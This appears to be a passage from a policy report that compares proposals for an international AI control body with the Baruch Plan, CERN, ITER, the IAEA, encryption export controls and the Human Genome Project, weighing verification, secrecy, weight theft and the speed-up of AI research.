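Unlike the Soviet Union, an AI company has no army and no veto at the UN, and its own government can order it to admit inspectors. Anthropic even invited in METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR's team spent about 11 weeks examining internal company data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped competitors. So a detailed inspection of a leading AI company is practical, but an agency that relied on invitations would not control what it could publish. METR is also American, and Anthropic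 might be much less willing to admit inspectors from China.

A restrictive mandate is harder to agree on for AI because a limit would immediately cost existing companies and their customers money. The consultants of 1946 expected atomic power to become a large industry, but nobody was yet earning anything from it. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of frontier AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or about 15-fold over the two years.

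For about two decades, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND report, finds some evidence that American software companies lost market share as a result, while determined foreign users got strong encryption anyway. The government dropped most of the controls a few years after a critical report in 1996. Limits on AI would face the same pressure if they applied in only one country, which is a good reason to make them international.

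AI's commercial value makes it easier to fund an international body and recruit members. ITER's members have waited decades for results, but an AI body that controlled access to a good model could offer new members something useful immediately, and could also charge for access.

### Software that anyone can copy

A country that stole the design of the atomic bomb still needed uranium mines and a plutonium plant to build one. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American bomb in 1945 but didn't test its own until 1949. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, because the expensive training has already been done. One theft could therefore permanently defeat a limit, and inspectors would have no physical material to recover.

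Backovsky and Bryson argue in *Going Nuclear?* that digital technology, like nuclear technology, is physical. They point out that computation takes equipment, space and energy, and that data centres need much the same protection as nuclear power plants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* similarly treats the differences between AI and nuclear technology as a matter of degree. This argument works well for training and for running a large model for millions of users, but less well for a stolen model that a small group runs for its own purposes.

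Because AI models can be copied, their benefits would also be easier to share than those of atomic energy, provided that the international body could protect the weights. The Atomic Development Authority would have had to lease fuel to each country and monitor what happened to it. An AI body could let every member use a model over the internet, keep the weights to itself, and cut off any member that misused the model.

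### Secrecy since 2021

In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe called AI "more international, broadly held, and public" than nuclear technology had been. Developers still publish a lot of research and release the weights of many capable models, but they no longer release everything at the frontier. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

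Withholding these methods was probably justified, since publishing them would help attackers. But other governments now know that American companies have models with important abilities, and they can't tell how far those abilities extend. This makes it harder to carry out verification and to build trust before an agreement. The secrecy around the bomb led American planners to overestimate their own arsenal, and governments could misjudge AI just as badly.

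Secrecy might make dangerous abilities easier to contain by limiting who has them, but two companies found these weaknesses separately, so secrecy at one would not have stopped the other. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord drew a similar lesson from Soviet spying on the American bomb project. Ord expects important ideas in AI to leak even under wartime security, so the leading developer would have little time to work on safety before rivals caught up.

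Nuclear powers also revealed their progress whenever they tested a bomb. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test within a week. A company that trains a much better model gives off no such signal, and even a careful observer of its products could be misled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that released models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one sudden jump. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is clear only when unreleased models are included. An agency meant to act when AI reaches a certain level therefore could not rely on counting chips alone and would need to test models before their release.

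### Visible harm

After Hiroshima, governments knew what an atomic bomb could do. Zaidi and Dafoe expected the risks of AI to seem subtle, theoretical or even fantastic by comparison. Belfield's paper on an IAEA for AI lists three main criticisms of the idea: that software is intangible, that the IAEA has failed, and that there is no agreement about the risk. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that descriptions of an AI catastrophe were less detailed than those of nuclear war, and that speculative risks were unlikely to produce a strong consensus.

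There are now more examples of the danger from AI. METR has investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cryptographic findings gave the US government a specific reason to speed up its move to new encryption standards. These cases make the danger easier to explain to a minister, but neither is anything like the destruction of a city.

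This difference may matter less than it seems. Hiroshima made the danger obvious but did not produce an agreement. It also showed how valuable the bomb was, and Stalin began his crash programme within weeks. An AI disaster could similarly frighten some governments into signing a treaty and convince others that they need to get the technology first.

### The speed of AI development

METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The range is 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier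 work may be slower.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling implies a much larger change inside the company. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. A model's ability depends on the amount of computation used to train it and on how efficient the training methods are. If only the methods improve faster, they have to speed up by more than the total. For example, if computation and methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total to four units means that methods must contribute three.
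2. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work done, so methods that improve two to three times as fast need four to nine times as much work.
3. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so the company needs still more work to keep up the new pace. Cotra arrives at roughly ten times as much as its human researchers could do alone.

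Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close. Both numbers are uncertain, and staff may misjudge their own productivity. But if the numbers are even roughly right, an agency could not monitor AI research by counting researchers, because most of the additional work would not appear on any staff list.

CERN took almost five years to go from the first proposal to a treaty in force, and ITER took almost 22. If AI now develops twice as fast as it did before October 2025, it would make nearly ten years of progress at the old rate in the time it took to found CERN, and about 44 years of progress in the time it took to found ITER. At the lower estimate of 1.4 times, the figure for CERN would still be almost seven years.

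Another measure leads to the same conclusion without assuming any recent acceleration. METR rates software tasks by how long they would take a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest tasks the best model could complete about half the time rose from about 5 hours to about 12 between two models released ten weeks apart. The second figure is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. The longer trend is more reliable, with the length doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, it would double eight times in the time it took to found CERN, going from 12 hours to about a year and a half of full-time work.

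Nobody can be confident that the trend will continue for that long. Still, a treaty that set a fixed level of AI ability as the danger point could be out of date before its members ratified it, so the founders would need to let a smaller committee change its technical limits. Backovsky and Bryson defend the nuclear comparison but accept that the world cannot wait as long for an AI control regime as it did for the IAEA, which was founded 12 years after Hiroshima.

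Rapid improvement in chips does help verification in one way. Plutonium from 1946 would still work in a bomb today, but chips lose most of their relative value within a few years. An agency that tracked all new chips would soon cover most of the world's AI computing power, even if it never found every old one. Better algorithms would reduce this benefit by letting people do more with old chips.

### Whether more capability keeps adding advantage

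A country with a *secure second-strike capability* can retaliate even after a surprise nuclear attack, so more warheads add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe saw no comparable point for AI, beyond which more capability adds little security. If there is none, a country that signs a limit will always have a reason to break it, and its rivals will always have a reason to suspect that it will. The agreement would need stronger sanctions and smaller steps, and it would be harder to sustain.

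Faster progress makes this worse by raising the value of a lead. A country six months ahead has systems twice as capable as its rival's if AI capability doubles every six months, and four times as capable if it doubles every three.

The Baruch Plan is a better guide here than the later nuclear treaties, because in 1946 the two superpowers were not yet vulnerable to each other. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once they were, and doubt that a comparable AI agreement is likely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would be. Hendrycks and colleagues have tried to describe such a balance, which they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, in which each side would deter the other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI infrastructure. This might substitute for mutual nuclear vulnerability,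 but the threat would have to remain credible as each side improved its defences.

### What three cases can show

This report compares the Baruch Plan, CERN and ITER because people who write about AI cite them. They are not a representative sample of international organisations, and comparing them can't show what causes success.

The failure of the Baruch Plan is weak evidence about the chances of similar plans. Suppose someone starts with no idea how likely such a plan is to succeed, and treats every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally plausible. The average is 50 per cent. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the new estimate after *n* attempts with *s* successes:

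(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With one attempt and no successes, the estimated chance that the next plan will succeed is 1/3. Someone using this estimate should be more pessimistic after the failure, but not nearly certain that the next plan will fail.

People choose CERN and ITER as models partly because they survived, which makes them a biased sample. The European Launcher Development Organisation, by contrast, failed. European governments set it up in the early 1960s to build a rocket together. Britain built the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third, and the rocket never put a satellite into orbit. The members replaced the organisation with the European Space Agency in 1975. ITER also divides its machine among its members, so anyone who looked only at ITER might miss that some projects organised this way fail.

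The three cases also differ in too many ways for their outcomes alone to show which differences mattered. The Baruch Plan would have restricted dangerous work, needed Soviet participation, and came before the United States had a serious nuclear rival. CERN ran a laboratory, excluded the superpowers, and began after both had the bomb. The best reason to think the mandate mattered is that documents show both the American and Soviet governments objected to what the plan would have required of them.

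Some attempts to restrict a dangerous technology have succeeded, but none of them is among these three cases. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) names the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons agreements as the strongest precedents for binding limits on AI. Backovsky and Bryson attribute the IAEA's success to a combination of technical expertise, legitimacy and a secretariat with some independence from governments. In 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the United States before the Security Council over Iraq's weapons. An AI body could copy these features without treating chips exactly like uranium. But the IAEA mainly checks countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, so its success is much weaker evidence that the leading powers would accept limits on their own most advanced work.

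### What broader comparisons have found

Hatz reviewed 43 English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Many of the works on institutions discuss the IAEA as a model, but most of these also stress its limits, and many reject copying any single organisation.

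Hatz's main conclusion is that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides concepts such as deterrence, provides warnings from failed plans, and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan has served the last two purposes. Boudreaux and colleagues use it as a warning that rivals will reject a scheme that locks in one country's lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Acheson-Lilienthal Report to argue that governments should at least consider international control of dangerous new technologies.

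The conclusion is reasonable, but Hatz's selection of works favours it. Hatz included only works that engaged closely with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, and someone who thinks the comparison is useless has little reason to write one. The review also does not cover anything published only in Chinese, which is an important gap because any serious agreement would need China.

Vermeer's comparison is broader, covering nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these technologies because influential people were already proposing to apply the rules for them to AI, and because they differed enough to offer different lessons. The table gives Vermeer's judgements on four characteristics. The last column, which is not from the RAND report, assesses frontier AI at the end of 2026 on the same characteristics.

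| | Nuclear | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering (1970s) | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security or safety risks** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Dual use** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Hard to enter the field** | Yes | Less so over time | No | No | Yes, though easier for older levels of ability |
| **Physical assets to control** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Chips, but not weights |

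Vermeer's choice of model depends on AI's risks and costs. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can track, nuclear rules are the most relevant. If it poses little risk, the internet is a better guide. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, governments should avoid repeating the mistakes they made with encryption.

By these criteria, frontier AI is now closest to nuclear technology. But models as capable as today's frontier systems will later be cheap, and once people can download a model's weights, it is more like encryption software. An institution modelled on nuclear control could therefore work for the newest systems but lose control of them a few years later. Its main value might be giving everyone time to prepare.

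### The internet and the Human Genome Project

The case for the internet model is that a global technology can work well without a central authority. Komaitis holds up as a model a group of separate organisations, each with a narrow job that it understands, and new ones formed as new problems arose. The US government paid for much of the early research, then deliberately left control to private organisations. According to Vermeer, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards, even refused an American request to change its protocols to make lawful surveillance easier.

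For AI, this approach could produce common tests and methods much faster than a treaty could. It would also keep knowledge about AI from concentrating in one agency or a few companies.

Internet standards work largely because people want to connect. A network that ignores them cuts itself off from the others, so nobody has to punish it. An AI developer, however, can ignore a safety standard and still have a working model, possibly sooner. Vermeer also notes that the internet posed no obvious threat to human safety when it began, so its founders had no reason to design bodies that could stop anyone.

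Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, prefers the Human Genome Project as a model and calls nuclear weapons a "counter-productive analogy" because the comparison has distorted ideas about what AI can do. There is a lot to admire in the project. Research centres in six countries worked from 1990 to 2003 to read nearly all of the human genetic code. In 1996 they agreed to publish new data within 24 hours. When a private company, Celera, set out to read the genome first and sell access to its data, the public project kept a free version available to everyone. The American funders also set aside a few per cent of their budget to study the ethical and social consequences.

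The Human Genome Project is a strong precedent for a publicly funded AI project that serves science. It avoided some of ITER's problems because laboratories could divide the genome into pieces that did not have to fit together physically. But it is not a precedent for control, because it gave nobody authority over what other people did with genetics, and its practice of publishing within a day would be reckless for a dangerous AI method.

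In the 1970s geneticists agreed to pause certain experiments. They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a modified microbe might spread cancer. In 1975 about 140 people, including five scientists from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. Vermeer regards the episode as a success and notes that academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause.

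The Asilomar pause is better evidence for voluntary limits on AI than the internet or the Human Genome Project. But it was temporary, it covered a small field whose members broadly agreed on the risks, and hardly anyone had a business that depended on the experiments. Geneticists later found it much harder to agree about editing human embryos, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies despite public warnings and Chinese regulations. A 2023 call for a pause in AI development also failed, and Vermeer notes that even many of its signatories ignored it.
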